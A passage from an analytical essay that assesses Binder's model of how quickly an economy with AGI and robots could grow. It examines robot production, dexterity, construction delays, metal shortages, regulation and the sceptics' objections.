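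The transition estimate could still be too short. The model has only 71 sectors and counts electrical equipment and household appliances as one product, so it treats capacity to make washing machines as capacity to make transformers. Gas turbines are part of a broad machinery sector, so the single-crystal casting that limits turbine production cannot appear as a bottleneck. A version with separate sectors for this equipment would be harder to solve but would test the energy estimate much better.

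The number of robots has to grow quickly too. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total. Binder's transition model has more than 20 million after about four years. Reaching that number from 100,000 would require doubling roughly every six months. Car factories could supply much of the capacity, since cars and robots use similar parts, but they would first need new production lines and a robot design that worked.

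### Dexterity and tasks that machines cannot do

The most serious doubt is whether robots will be good enough soon after AI masters cognitive work. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* argues that intelligence and physical work complement each other, and that robots and assembly equipment are not doubling in capability every six months. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over physical work decades after cognitive work.

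Binder replies that hardware is not the main obstacle. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later used them for surgery and underwater construction. A machine with a good enough controller can therefore do skilled work. An AI system able to do every remote job would already understand space, forces and real-time control, so Binder expects that it could also control robots.

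The examples show that clumsy hands can do more than most people expect. They are less convincing about cost and speed, because operators used these machines mainly where people could not go or where precision mattered more than time. The growth calculation also assumes that the necessary robotics research is finished. Binder says so explicitly in the comments on the first part of the series, and accepts that growth could slow considerably, though probably not for long, if computing needs were 1,000 times higher than assumed.

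Some tasks might still need people even when robots can do most of the others. Binder argues that workers freed from the automated tasks could do these. If people had to handle one task in 20 and all workers moved to those tasks, Binder calculates that production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gave a ceiling of only about 3.6 times current output when machines do 95% of tasks, but that figure assumes the number of workers on the remaining tasks stays fixed.

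Binder's assumption is reasonable over decades but much less so over four years. Former accountants could not all become line workers in the time it takes to train one apprentice, because there would be too few experienced line workers to teach them. AI instruction might shorten the training, which is another reason to develop it before robots are ready.

### Old production methods, delays and depletion

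The 2017 tables describe factories designed for human workers. An automated economy would not need offices, canteens or payroll departments, and factories could use cheap equipment that wears out quickly instead of machines that last 30 years. Binder estimates that such changes could reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. The tables also assume that twice the inputs always produce twice the output. That assumption is sensible for an established product but not for a new foundry whose first turbine blades fail inspection. The faster estimates are less reliable because they combine several uncertain changes.

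Construction delays slow growth less than their length suggests. In the simplest version of Binder's model, equipment that would produce growth of k a year without a delay produces growth of g when it enters service L years after companies pay for it:

g = k·e^(−gL)

With k = 0.8, this gives the following doubling times.

| Delay before equipment enters service | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
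| None | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 2.9 years |

Even if every new machine took as long to arrive as a large gas turbine does today, an economy that reinvested everything would double in about three years. Its firms would order far more machines than they needed at the time, because they would know how much larger the economy would be on delivery. Real manufacturers have been reluctant to order ahead like this since their last boom ended.

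The more detailed model in the third part removes regulatory delays and leaves out order backlogs for turbines and transformers, on the grounds that a queue is different from the time it takes to build something. That is right for a long-run growth rate, but during the first few years buyers would have to wait in those queues, and new AI investors would join them.

Chips could cause another early shortage. Commenters on the first part of the series suggested that factories for the most advanced chips might expand more slowly than anything else. Binder doubts this, because chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but says the question needs more investigation. Even a product that makes up a small share of equipment can limit production if nothing can replace it, as the current shortage of memory chips shows.

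Metal shortages are a smaller worry. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so it can become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two or three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Together, the extra mining costs would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

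These estimates measure the cost of extraction, but opening mines also takes time. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment with current methods would take about 800 million tonnes of copper, as much as people have mined in all of history. Today's mines would need about 35 years to produce it. Aluminium could replace much of the copper in cables, motors and transformers, though these would then be larger. Robots might dig shafts faster, but a mining company would still have to find the ore and get permission to dig.

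### Regulation and public consent

Binder thinks regulation would slow automated industry but could not stop it for long. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and countries that refused them would fall behind. Competition between governments makes this plausible for factories, since companies can often choose where to build them.

A robot factory could move to wherever electricity was plentiful, but not all the households and industries that already face shortages could follow it. Supplying them where they are can require power lines that cross several states, and one restrictive state on the route can block a line even if its neighbours are permissive. Opposition might also grow if people saw robots taking jobs building power plants that mostly supplied more robots.

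### Whether the argument answers the sceptics

Binder concedes the sceptics' literal claim. In these calculations, software does not expand the economy until it controls machines, and factories must build those machines. If AGI arrived without robots, employers would still be short of electricians, although they might get more work out of the ones they had.

The argument does contradict the stronger view that physical labour must remain scarce however capable AI becomes. If robots could do the work, the supply of labour could grow as fast as factories could build them, which is a serious reason not to treat today's number of electricians as a permanent limit. Language models would play a partial role, planning the work and helping to design the factories while other models controlled the robots' movements.

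Vasco Grilo, introducing a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, writes that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about its likelihood. Binder doesn't claim to know whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If AGI came with capable robots in 2030, electricity generation might double by about 2034. Even then, a utility that needs more line workers in 2029 would have to start training most of them now.
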